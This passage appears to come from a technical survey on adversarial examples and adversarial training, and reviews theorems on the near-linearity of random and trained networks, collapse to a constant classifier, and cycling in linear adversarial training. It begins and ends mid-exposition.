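The hard part is to show that the tangent stays accurate over the whole step. By the integral formula for the tangent error, it does if the gradient changes little during the step. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only where a unit switches on or off. A step of length 1 at right angles to $x$ turns the input by an angle of about $1/\sqrt d$, and a random unit switches with probability equal to that angle divided by $\pi$. For $d = 3{,}072$, about 0.6% of the units switch. Their contributions have random signs, like those of the other units, so the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length.

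This estimate is for a step chosen without knowledge of the weights. An attacker who knows the weights could look for a direction in which unusually many units switch, but Bubeck and colleagues ruled this out. For one fixed perturbation, a large change in the gradient is exponentially unlikely. They summed the probabilities of such a change over a fine grid of all perturbations up to a given length, and the total was still small. The gradient is therefore nearly constant for every perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the attacker needs only a far shorter one.

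The argument holds only for certain network widths $m$. For smooth activations, the bound on the gradient's change contains the factor $\sqrt{\log m / d}$, so it becomes useless once $m$ grows exponentially with $d$. For ReLU units, $m$ must be between roughly $d \log^2 d$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Daniely and Shacham had already covered widths much smaller than $d$ in 2020, using a multi-step attack.

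The linearity here is only local, and the network does not follow one affine function across its inputs. Since $\max(t,0) = t/2 + |t|/2$, a random ReLU network is the sum of a linear function, with weight vector proportional to $\sum_i a_i w_i$, and a second part that bends at the kink of every unit. The two parts contribute equally to the squared length of the gradient, so the gradients at two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of only about one half. But the linear part is enough for an attack, and Bubeck and colleagues noted that a step along $\sum_i a_i w_i$, which does not depend on the input, would also flip the sign of the output.

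### Depth, width and convolution

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to random ReLU networks of any constant depth. They wrote the change in the gradient between two inputs as a sum over hidden layers, where each term is the effect of the units that switch on or off in that layer. The size of a term depends mostly on the narrowest layer before it, because the whole neighbourhood of the input must pass through that layer.

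The theorem requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Networks whose layer widths are polynomial in one another satisfy this condition once they are large enough. The power grows in proportion to the depth, and the bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with the depth, so the theorem becomes weaker as layers are added.

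Some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows as a suitable polynomial in $d$, a random ReLU network has a constant probability of computing a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Depth alone causes this, before any training.

The upper limits on width seemed to leave open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than merely wide ones. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, called this puzzling because the two generalise similarly. They removed the upper limit and allowed almost any activation function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. Their result covers two-layer and multi-layer fully connected networks as the width and the number of inputs both go to infinity.

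The proof shows that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than throughout the neighbourhood. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. But which hidden units respond, and how strongly, depends on the weight matrix $W$ only through the product $Wx$. Once $Wx$ is fixed, the part of $W$ perpendicular to $x$ is still random and independent of $Wx$, so one can calculate the distribution of the output after the step.

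Two recent papers treat random convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and shares its weights with other units. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers any constant depth with no restriction on width. Its proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to the rotations of $d$-dimensional space. Such an inequality gives a lower bound on how much of a space lies close to the boundary of a large set. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) obtains a shorter perturbation, of the same order as in fully connected networks, and shows that one gradient step finds it. This length is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear function needs a perturbation of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. The result requires constant depth and, unlike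 the 2025 paper, widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer.

The isoperimetric proof weakens the case for linearity as the cause of adversarial examples, since such examples exist in these networks whether or not the output is nearly linear. Linearity is still needed to explain why they are easy to find. Isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them, a limitation Montanari and Wu observed in earlier arguments of this kind.

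### Trained networks that stay near their starting weights

None of these theorems is about a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues asked, as an open question, whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of their random starting point. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that they do in the lazy training regime, where the hidden layer is so wide that each unit's weights need to move only a tiny distance, of order $1/\sqrt m$, for the network to fit the data. The network is then nearly linear in its *weights*, which is a different property from being nearly linear in its input.

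Wang and colleagues proved the second property too. For a two-layer ReLU network and any fixed input, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step on the input of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the prediction. This holds simultaneously for every network whose weights lie within the lazy distance of the start, however it was trained, because weight changes this small can change the output and the gradient only slightly. All of these networks, including those that classify clean data well, therefore have at least 90% error against an attacker with a budget of that order, up to logarithmic factors.

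The result is asymptotic and requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If that constant is 1, such a width exists only for inputs with about three million coordinates or more. But Wang and colleagues confirmed in experiments with trained two-layer networks that robust accuracy drops sharply at perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$ for inputs of length 1. They also found that robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their initial values. Lazy training thus preserves the local linearity of random weights, and networks that leave the lazy regime can avoid some of the resulting vulnerability.

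### Early training as linear regression

Gradient descent also favours linear functions early in training, even when the network later leaves the lazy regime. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) compares a two-layer network with a linear model that starts from zero and is trained on the same data with the same step size. The analysis assumes inputs with many weakly correlated coordinates, a squared loss, and a network whose output is exactly zero at the start.

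To see why the two match, suppose that training adjusts the first layer on one example $x$. The output at another input $x'$ changes in proportion to a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. With inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and standard Gaussian weights, it equals

$$K(x,x') = \Big(\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \phi'\big(w_i^\top x/\sqrt d\big)\,\phi'\big(w_i^\top x'/\sqrt d\big)\Big)\cdot \frac{x^\top x'}{d},$$

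where $\phi$ is the activation function. For ReLU units, the first factor is the fraction of units that are on for both inputs. In many dimensions, two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so whether a unit is on for one tells us almost nothing about whether it is on for the other. The first factor is then close to $\tfrac14$ for nearly every pair. What remains is $x^\top x'/d$ times a constant, which is the kernel of linear regression.

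Hu and colleagues proved that the small errors in the kernel's entries do not add up to a large error over $n$ training examples. The largest eigenvalue of the linear model's kernel matrix is of order $n/d$, and the difference between this matrix and the network's is smaller in spectral norm by a factor of $d^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant below $\tfrac14$. The result requires about $d^{1+\alpha}$ training examples and about as many hidden units. That is only slightly more hidden units than inputs, and far fewer than lazy training requires.

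Under these conditions, the network and the linear model make nearly the same predictions for about $(d \log d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is true on both the training data and new inputs from the same distribution, whatever the labels. That many steps is enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit if the data vary by a comparable amount in every direction. If training stops at this point, the network has hardly used its nonlinear capacity.

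Training the second layer adds a term that depends on the length of the input. Most inputs in this setting have almost the same length, so the term often has no visible effect. But Hu and colleagues showed that when the labels depend on the length, a purely linear model is a much worse approximation to the network.

They tested the theory beyond its assumptions by training a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. For the first 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model. After that, the networks made progress on the part of the task that no linear function of the pixels could fit.

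The result therefore concerns global linearity in partly trained networks. At least for early training, it supports Goodfellow and colleagues' guess that different networks resemble one linear classifier. But it does not show that these networks are locally linear. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the network and the linear model may differ greatly where data are sparse, and a perturbed image may well lie in such a region.

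### Feature averaging

The early linear phase matters partly because continued training does not always move the network towards a more robust nonlinear solution. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example. The data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, with Gaussian noise around each. The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units. Half the units add to the output and half subtract from it, and gradient descent trains only the first layer.

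One robust solution to this problem gives each cluster its own hidden unit, with a bias that keeps the unit off for points from other clusters. This network withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$, the same order as the distance between clusters.

Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small starting weights instead gives every adding unit nearly the same weight vector, proportional to the sum of the centres in the positive class, and every subtracting unit nearly the same vector, proportional to the corresponding sum for the negative class. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

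The smaller radius follows from a short calculation. Take an input at a positive centre and perturb it by

$$\rho = \frac1k\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j - \sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of positive and negative clusters. This moves the input slightly away from every positive centre and slightly towards every negative one. A unit that responds to a single cluster registers only one of these $k$ changes. A unit that responds to the sum registers all the changes for its class, and together they cancel the whole difference between the adding and the subtracting units. The perturbation has length $\sqrt{d/k}$. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, that is 17.5, while the centres are 78 apart.

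This network has a linear decision boundary, although its output is only piecewise linear. If both classes have equally many clusters, the boundary's weight vector points from the average of one class to the average of the other. The nearest centroid classifier has the same direction, so the boundary has no tilt in Tanay and Griffin's sense. It is still about $\sqrt k$ times less robust than the best network. Even a well-regularised linear classifier can therefore have poor robustness when each class consists of many separate clusters.

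The theorem applies to fully trained networks, and the linearity of the boundary is global. It assumes that the number of inputs grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$ and that the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular. The averaging also occurs well outside these strict limits. In a synthetic experiment with 10 clusters and 3,072 inputs, the learned weights lined up about equally with every centre of their class.

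Training on more detailed labels prevented the averaging. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained a similar network to predict which cluster each input came from, each group of units aligned with one cluster centre, and the resulting two-class predictor was robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. It was less robust on this two-group task than a ResNet18 trained on all ten classes. This agrees with the theory, but they did not test whether either network was close to linear. Merging the classes also removes information from the labels, which could hurt robustness in other ways.

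### Input directions that the data never use

Boundary tilting requires directions in which the data hardly vary. These directions also allow a proof of local linearity that holds however long training lasts. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) assumed that all training inputs lie in a flat subspace of dimension $\ell$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space, and studied a two-layer network in which gradient descent trains only the first layer.

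Every gradient update to a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace that contains the data. Training therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace. That part keeps its random starting value, and an argument like that of Bubeck and colleagues applies there. Melamed and colleagues proved that, for perturbations perpendicular to the data and much shorter than $\sqrt{d-\ell}$, the perpendicular part of the input gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of its length.

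*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), an earlier paper by Melamed with Yehudai and Vardi, proved that adversarial examples exist in these directions in the same setting. According to *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), the length of the perturbation is at most of the order of the network's output at the input times $\sqrt{d/(d-\ell)}$. The square root is about 1.4 if the data leave half the directions unused, and it falls towards 1 as the subspace shrinks.

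The proof of local linearity requires a smooth activation whose slope never falls below some positive value, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. This excludes ordinary ReLU units. The proof also requires about as many hidden units as there are unused directions. The result depends on plain gradient descent, because weight decay shrinks the weights in every direction at every step, so their random part would gradually disappear. Photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the problem.

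Melamed and colleagues also measured linearity on image classifiers. They moved each test image to the edge of the perturbation budget in 100 steps and recorded how far the gradient drifted from its starting value, relative to its original length. In random directions the drift was very small. In the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient little, but the changes added up to a larger total. The average drift was nearly the same for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 3,072 inputs and an ImageNet classifier with 150,528. They took this as a sign of near-linearity in adversarial directions as well. By their own definition, though, the drift should shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and comparing two classifiers with different architectures and budgets cannot show that it does.

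Better evidence came from an attack that relies on the linear approximation. For a linear classifier with several classes, the distance to each wrong class is the logit gap divided by the size of the gradient difference. Melamed and colleagues used this ratio to choose which nine classes to attack. On nine robust image classifiers, the method matched or slightly beat AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that chooses its target classes by their logits alone. On the best ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, in about a fifth of the time. The linear ranking was good enough to make the other attacks in AutoAttack unnecessary.

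All of these classifiers were trained for robustness, and none was fully connected, so the measurements reveal little about ordinary training. Melamed and colleagues acknowledged that the success of multi-step attacks shows standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did far worse against PGD than against FGSM.

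## Adversarial training of linear classifiers and the collapse to a constant

For a two-class linear classifier, one gradient step solves the inner maximisation exactly. The min-max objective then becomes an ordinary minimisation that we can largely solve by hand. As the budget grows, the weights on weak features reach zero first. Above a certain budget, all the weights are zero and the classifier gives every input the same output.

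### One perturbation for each class

Write the two labels as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x + b$. The logistic loss is

$$\zeta\big(-y(w^\top x + b)\big), \qquad \zeta(t) = \log(1 + e^t).$$

Because $\zeta$ is an increasing function, the most damaging perturbation is the one that lowers $y\,w^\top(x + \delta)$ the most. The largest possible reduction is the familiar shift $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which the attacker achieves with

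$$\delta^* = -y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w).$$

This is also the FGSM perturbation.

The formula for $\delta^*$ does not contain the input $x$, so every input of a class receives the same perturbation, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The attack moves the whole class towards the decision boundary without changing its shape. The paper uses the hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, but the same argument holds for any loss that falls as the margin grows.

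Substituting $\delta^*$ into the min-max objective removes the inner maximisation:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\;\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big).$$

The norm is convex, and $\zeta$ is convex and increasing, so the objective is convex in the weights. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, which is not true of the min-max objective for a neural network.

### How the objective differs from an ℓ1 penalty

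Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this objective resembles logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\;\zeta\big(-y(w^\top x + b)\big) + \lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The difference is that adversarial training puts the norm inside $\zeta$. An ordinary penalty charges the same price $\lambda$ for each unit of $\|w\|_1$, however well the classifier fits the data. In adversarial training, the price is the derivative of the loss with respect to the norm:

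$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}\;\sigma\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

The expectation is the average probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the attack. With a budget of 0.1, an input that is still classified correctly by a margin of 5 after the attack adds 0.0007 to the penalty, one on the boundary adds 0.05, and one misclassified by a margin of 5 adds 0.099.

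The adversarial penalty therefore fades when the classifier is confident. If some weight vector and bias classify every point in every box correctly, scaling both up sends the loss towards zero, so the weights grow without limit, as they do in ordinary logistic regression on separable data. An ordinary penalty with any positive $\lambda$ would keep them finite. On data that the classifier fits poorly, the adversarial penalty stays large, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

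With more than two classes, the ordinary penalty also overestimates the damage an attacker can do. It penalizes each class's weight vector as if the attacker could perturb the input separately for each one, but usually no single perturbation lines up with all of the weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the coefficient of an $\ell_1$ penalty has to be smaller than the perturbation budget it is meant to protect against.

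### Linear regression

The penalty behaves differently when the output is a number and the loss is the squared error. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that for a linear prediction $\beta^\top x$ the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big(y - \beta^\top(x + \delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \beta^\top x| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_1\big)^2 .$$

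The attacker pushes each prediction further in the direction it is already wrong, so the perturbation depends on the sign of the error at each input and is no longer the same for a whole class.

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a cross term, and $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_1^2$. The last of these remains even when the fit is perfect, so in regression the penalty never fades. Ribeiro and Schön proved that the average attacked error is always between one and two times

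$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - \beta^\top x)^2 + \varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_1^2 .$$

This is close to the objective of the lasso, which is linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the $\ell_2$ norm replaces the $\ell_1$ norm, and the objective resembles that of ridge regression. Training remains a convex problem in both cases.

They also used the formula to show that a regression on many weak features can be accurate on clean inputs but fragile under attack. Suppose that $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and that each of $m$ features equals $y/\sqrt m$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. If every feature has weight $1/\sqrt m$, the squared error is $1/m$, which approaches 0 as $m$ grows. But $\|\beta\|_1 = \sqrt m$, so the attacked error grows in proportion to $m$. With 100 features and a budget of 0.1, the squared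 error is 0.01 on clean inputs and about 1.17 under attack, which is more than the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

### When the best classifier is a constant

In classification, a classifier with $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ gives both classes a probability of one half and has a loss of $\log 2$ at any budget. To find out when training can do better, suppose that the two classes are equally common, and move the weights a small distance $t$ from zero in a direction $v$. The slope of $\zeta$ at zero is one half, so the loss changes by

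$$\frac{t}{2}\Big(\varepsilon\|v\|_1 - v^\top \mathbb{E}[yx]\Big)$$

to first order. Moving the bias as well adds nothing, because the average of $y$ is zero.

The attacker's term grows with $\|v\|_1$. The gain from fitting the data is at most $\|v\|_1$ times the largest coordinate of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ in absolute value, and it reaches that size when $v$ puts all its weight on that coordinate. So if $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as that coordinate, no direction lowers the loss, and because the objective is convex, $w = 0$ is then a global minimum. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, some direction lowers the loss. Hence $w = 0$ is optimal exactly when

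$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\big\|_\infty .$$

With equally common classes, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is half the difference between the two classes' average inputs. The classifier collapses to a constant when the budget reaches half the largest gap between these averages in any single coordinate. The threshold is still half this gap when the classes are unequal in size, but the collapsed classifier then returns the class frequencies instead of one half. In Tanay and Griffin's problem of half-black and half-white images, the averages differ by 1 in every pixel on the right, so the threshold is 0.5, which is the budget that turns those pixels grey.

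Near $w = 0$, adversarial training behaves like an $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda = \varepsilon/2$, and both collapse to $w = 0$ at the same threshold. The same argument for linear regression gives a threshold of $\|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|_\infty / \mathbb{E}|y|$ when $y$ has mean zero. For the 100 weak features above, the threshold is about 0.125.

The threshold depends on neither the number of features nor their variance. For example, suppose there are 10,000 independent features with unit variance and class means of $\pm 0.05$. Together they classify clean inputs almost perfectly, since the combined signal is five standard deviations from the boundary. Yet a budget of 0.05 is enough to make adversarial training discard all of them.

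### A Gaussian example

Suppose $x$ has three independent coordinates with unit variance and class means $\pm\mu$, where $\mu = (0.5, 0.2, 0.05)$. Without an attacker, the best logistic classifier is $w = 2\mu = (1, 0.4, 0.1)$.

The attack moves each coordinate's mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$ if the classifier gives that coordinate a weight of the right sign. The data remain Gaussian, so the best response is twice the moved mean. A coordinate with a mean smaller than $\varepsilon$ would cross zero, which contradicts the sign of its weight, so its weight must be zero. The solution is twice the soft-thresholded mean:

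$$w_i = 2\,\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0).$$

| Budget | Optimal weights | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.4, 0.1) | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.3 | (0.4, 0, 0) | 69.1% | 57.9% |
| 0.49 | (0.02, 0, 0) | 69.1% | 50.4% |
| 0.5 or more | (0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary classifier would have an accuracy of 55.0% at a budget of 0.3. Adversarial training gains about three percentage points at that budget and loses about one and a half on clean inputs. As the budget approaches 0.5, the weights shrink and the loss rises to $\log 2$, both smoothly. Clean accuracy hardly changes until the threshold and then drops to chance, because the prediction depends only on the sign of the score.

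In this example, no classifier of any type can beat a constant, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move every coordinate's mean to zero in both classes, which makes their distributions identical. The collapse can also happen because the classifier is linear. Suppose a single feature is 0 in one class and either $-1$ or $1$, equally often, in the other. The feature has the same mean in both classes, so the best linear classifier is constant at every budget, including zero. A network that classifies by how far the feature is from zero would withstand any budget below 0.5.

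### Why alternating updates can cycle

The closed form is available only for linear models, so adversarial training in general alternates between the attack and the weight update. This procedure can fail to converge on a linear classifier, even though the min-max objective has a simple solution.

In the Gaussian example, the third coordinate has mean 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. Ordinary training gives this coordinate a weight of 0.1. Since the weight is positive, the attacker moves the mean down to $-0.05$. If we refit the classifier completely to the perturbed data, the weight becomes $-0.1$. The attacker then moves the mean up to 0.15, and the next refit gives a weight of 0.3. After that, the weight alternates between $-0.1$ and 0.3 and never reaches the optimum of 0. The weights on the other two coordinates reach 0.8 and 0.2 at the first refit and stay there.

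Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed when computing the gradient, but only where the worst perturbation is unique. At the optimum the third weight is zero, so every perturbation of the third coordinate gives the same loss and the theorem's condition fails.

Balcan and colleagues proved that the sign reversal is general. They assumed that the features are independent given the label, with means $\pm\mu_i$, and used the hinge loss with a penalty on the squared weights. If $|\mu_i| < \varepsilon$, a positive weight on feature $i$ in one round becomes zero or negative in the next, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. They then constructed data on which training never converges. One feature agrees with the label most of the time, and many others are only weakly related to it, with means below half the budget. If there are enough weak features and the penalty is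 strong enough, the classifier keeps a substantial part of its weight on them in every round.

The condition on the means reflects the fact that an attack makes a feature more informative when the feature's mean is below half the budget. For example, a feature with mean 0.01 carries almost no information, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 moves its mean to $-0.09$, which is nine times as far from zero and has the opposite sign. The next refit exploits this added information.

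Balcan and colleagues treated training as a game in which an attacker chooses the perturbations and a defender chooses the weights. They proved that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone, and that all equilibria have the same weights, which are zero on every feature with $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$. In the equilibrium they constructed, the attacker moves the mean of each of these features exactly to zero. In the Gaussian example, this means moving the third coordinate by 0.05 instead of 0.1. The defender then has no reason to use that feature, and since its weight is zero, the attacker loses nothing by moving it less.

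Minimising the closed-form objective directly also avoids the cycle, and it gives zero weight to the same features. Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data. Alternating training produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean inputs and zero accuracy under attack, because it relied on the weak features. On a task with two MNIST digits, they took five gradient steps on the weights between attacks. The weights changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training as under direct minimisation, and alternating training had lower robust accuracy.

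With only one gradient step between attacks, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. The researchers found this surprising, but it follows from the formulas. When no weight is exactly zero, the closed-form objective has the same gradient as the loss with the perturbations held fixed, so the two methods make the same update. They differ only when training takes several steps against old perturbations. Standard adversarial training takes one step per attack, so this experiment is weak evidence that it cycles as the theorem describes.

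### Gradient steps around a kink

Even with a single step per attack, training does not bring a weight to rest at zero, because the $|w_i|$ term gives the closed-form objective a kink there. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one input $x = 1$, one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. With a budget of 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss is 0.2 just to the left of $\theta = 0$ and 0.8 just to the right, so training still decreases $\theta$. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are $-0.1$ and 1.1, and the minimum is at the kink. The slope does not shrink to zero as $\theta$ approaches the minimum, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps stepping past it.

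Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied what happens to the classifier while it jumps. He used the linear loss $-y\,w^\top x$, whose worst case is $-y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With step size $\eta$ and a positive mean $\mu_j$, the average update of a weight is

$$w_j \;\leftarrow\; w_j + \eta\big(\mu_j - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j)\big).$$

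If $\varepsilon < \mu_j$, the weight grows forever. If $\varepsilon > \mu_j$, a positive weight falls by $\eta(\varepsilon - \mu_j)$ at each step and a negative weight rises by $\eta(\varepsilon + \mu_j)$. The upward steps are larger, so the weight needs fewer of them and spends most of its time above zero. Over a long run the rises and falls have to balance, so the weight is positive at a fraction $\tfrac12(1 + \mu_j/\varepsilon)$ of the steps. In Hayes's example, with $\mu_j = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, this is five steps out of six.

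The classifier needs only a positive weight on each feature to get the sign of the score right. In one dimension, with a mean of 1 and unit variance, Hayes found that training with a budget of 20 gave 84.06% accuracy on clean inputs, where the best possible is 84.13%. With 100 features and budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times the mean, the classifier reached perfect accuracy on clean inputs after about ten passes through the data under the linear, hinge and cross-entropy losses. At ten times the mean, the linear and cross-entropy losses gave average accuracies between 80% and 90%, while accuracy under the hinge loss swung from 0% around pass 80 to 100% around pass 175.

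These classifiers are close to the constant solution, and their accuracy comes from the step size. Each weight varies roughly evenly between $\eta(\mu_j - \varepsilon)$ and $\eta(\mu_j + \varepsilon)$, so its average is $\eta\mu_j$ whatever the budget $\varepsilon$. Hayes saw the average weight oscillate around the learning rate for the linear and hinge losses. With 100 features and his learning rate of 0.001, a typical score is about 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 52% in a logistic classifier. If the step size shrank to zero during training, the weights would shrink with it. Hayes did not claim that the classifiers are robust, and at these budgets they cannot be, since the attacker can move the average input of each class across the boundary.

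This kind of jumping also seems to occur in networks. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any model, the gradient with respect to the parameters can change abruptly when the worst perturbation does, and that the possible jump grows with the budget. They also measured the gradient over the last 2,000 updates of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It was almost zero after ordinary training but not after adversarial training, where larger budgets gave larger gradients.

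### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the worst-case loss of a linear model has no simple closed form, because each logit gap has its own worst corner of the box. Liu and colleagues proved that the collapse still happens for models with one weight vector per class and no biases. They studied the set of weights that do no better than a constant classifier, however they are rescaled. This set grows with the budget, and above some finite budget it contains all weights, so zero weights are optimal.

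The printed proof has a gap, because its threshold depends on the weights and grows without limit as they shrink, but the result is easy to prove another way. If the budget is at least as large as every coordinate of $x$ in absolute value, the box around $x$ contains the all-zero input. A linear model without biases gives all $K$ classes equal logits there, so its worst-case loss is at least $\log K$, which zero weights achieve.

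That budget is far larger than necessary for a dataset with several classes. The argument for two classes extends to $K$ equally common ones and gives the exact threshold. Move the weights from zero to $t v_1, \dots, t v_K$. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no logit gap, so we can assume that the $v_k$ sum to zero. To first order, the worst-case loss then changes by

$$\frac{t}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \Big(\varepsilon\|v_k\|_1 - v_k^\top\mu_k\Big),$$

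where $\mu_k$ is the average input of class $k$. Since the $v_k$ sum to zero, we may subtract any fixed vector $c$ from all the averages without changing the sum.

If no two class averages differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, we can set $c$ halfway between the largest and smallest averages in each coordinate. Every average is then within $\varepsilon$ of $c$ in each coordinate, so no term in the sum is negative and zero weights are optimal. If two averages differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in some coordinate, the loss falls when that coordinate gets a weight of $1$ for the class with the larger average and $-1$ for the other class. The threshold is again half the largest gap between two class averages in a single coordinate. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 0.5.

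### Constant networks

The proofs above depend on convexity, so they do not apply to neural networks, but networks sometimes also become constant after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer with 64 units. The small networks collapsed to a constant under PGD training, and the value of the min-max objective fell as the networks grew.

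Mądry and colleagues attributed the collapse to the network's limited capacity. A boundary that separates the data points may cut through the boxes around them, and separating the boxes can require a much more complicated boundary. A small network cannot represent such a boundary, so it loses accuracy on clean images. On this account, a constant classifier is close to the best a small network can do, as it is for a linear classifier above the threshold.

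Liu and colleagues found a different cause. A network with random initial weights starts out close to the constant solution. Averaged over ten random initializations, a CIFAR-10 network had a loss of 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 with a budget of 8/255, compared with 2.3026 for a constant classifier. With larger budgets, ResNet-18 had smaller gradients during its first 2,000 updates, its parameters moved less from their starting point, and its error under attack fell more slowly. LeNet, a small convolutional network, behaved the same way in its first 500 updates on MNIST. In some runs, the network never moved away from the constant solution.

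A ReLU network can also get permanently stuck during training. A unit that is off throughout the box (one kind of stable unit) passes no perturbation to the next layer, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If every unit in some layer is off for all training inputs, the later layers always receive the same input and the output is constant. The earlier layers receive no gradient, so they stop learning. Liu and colleagues reported that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large.

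To test whether limited capacity caused the failure, Liu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero to 0.4 during training. They used LeNet networks with the same layout of layers as those of Mądry and colleagues. At two and four times the width of Mądry and colleagues' smallest network, training with a fixed budget failed to converge, while training with a gradually increasing budget reached competitive robust accuracy. Warming up the learning rate instead was less reliable. For networks of these sizes, the constant classifier was therefore not the minimiser of the min-max objective, and training had failed to find a better solution. Liu and colleagues also cited work that obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones, which supports the same reading. They did not test the smallest size, so capacity may still be the limit there.

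No training schedule can help at very large budgets. Hayes trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD, and at budgets of 127/255 and 255/255 its accuracy on clean test images never rose above 10%, which is chance for ten classes. He contrasted this with his linear classifiers, which remained accurate at any budget, and warned against drawing conclusions about real datasets from Gaussian ones. The warning is reasonable, but the network had little to learn from, because an attacker with a budget of 127/255 can bring every pixel of every image to within one brightness level of the same grey.

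## How adversarial training makes fully connected networks more linear

For a linear classifier, the attacker's effect on the loss comes down to the norm of the weights. A neural network has no such formula, but expanding its loss around each input gives an approximate one. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, both at $x$. To second order,

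$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

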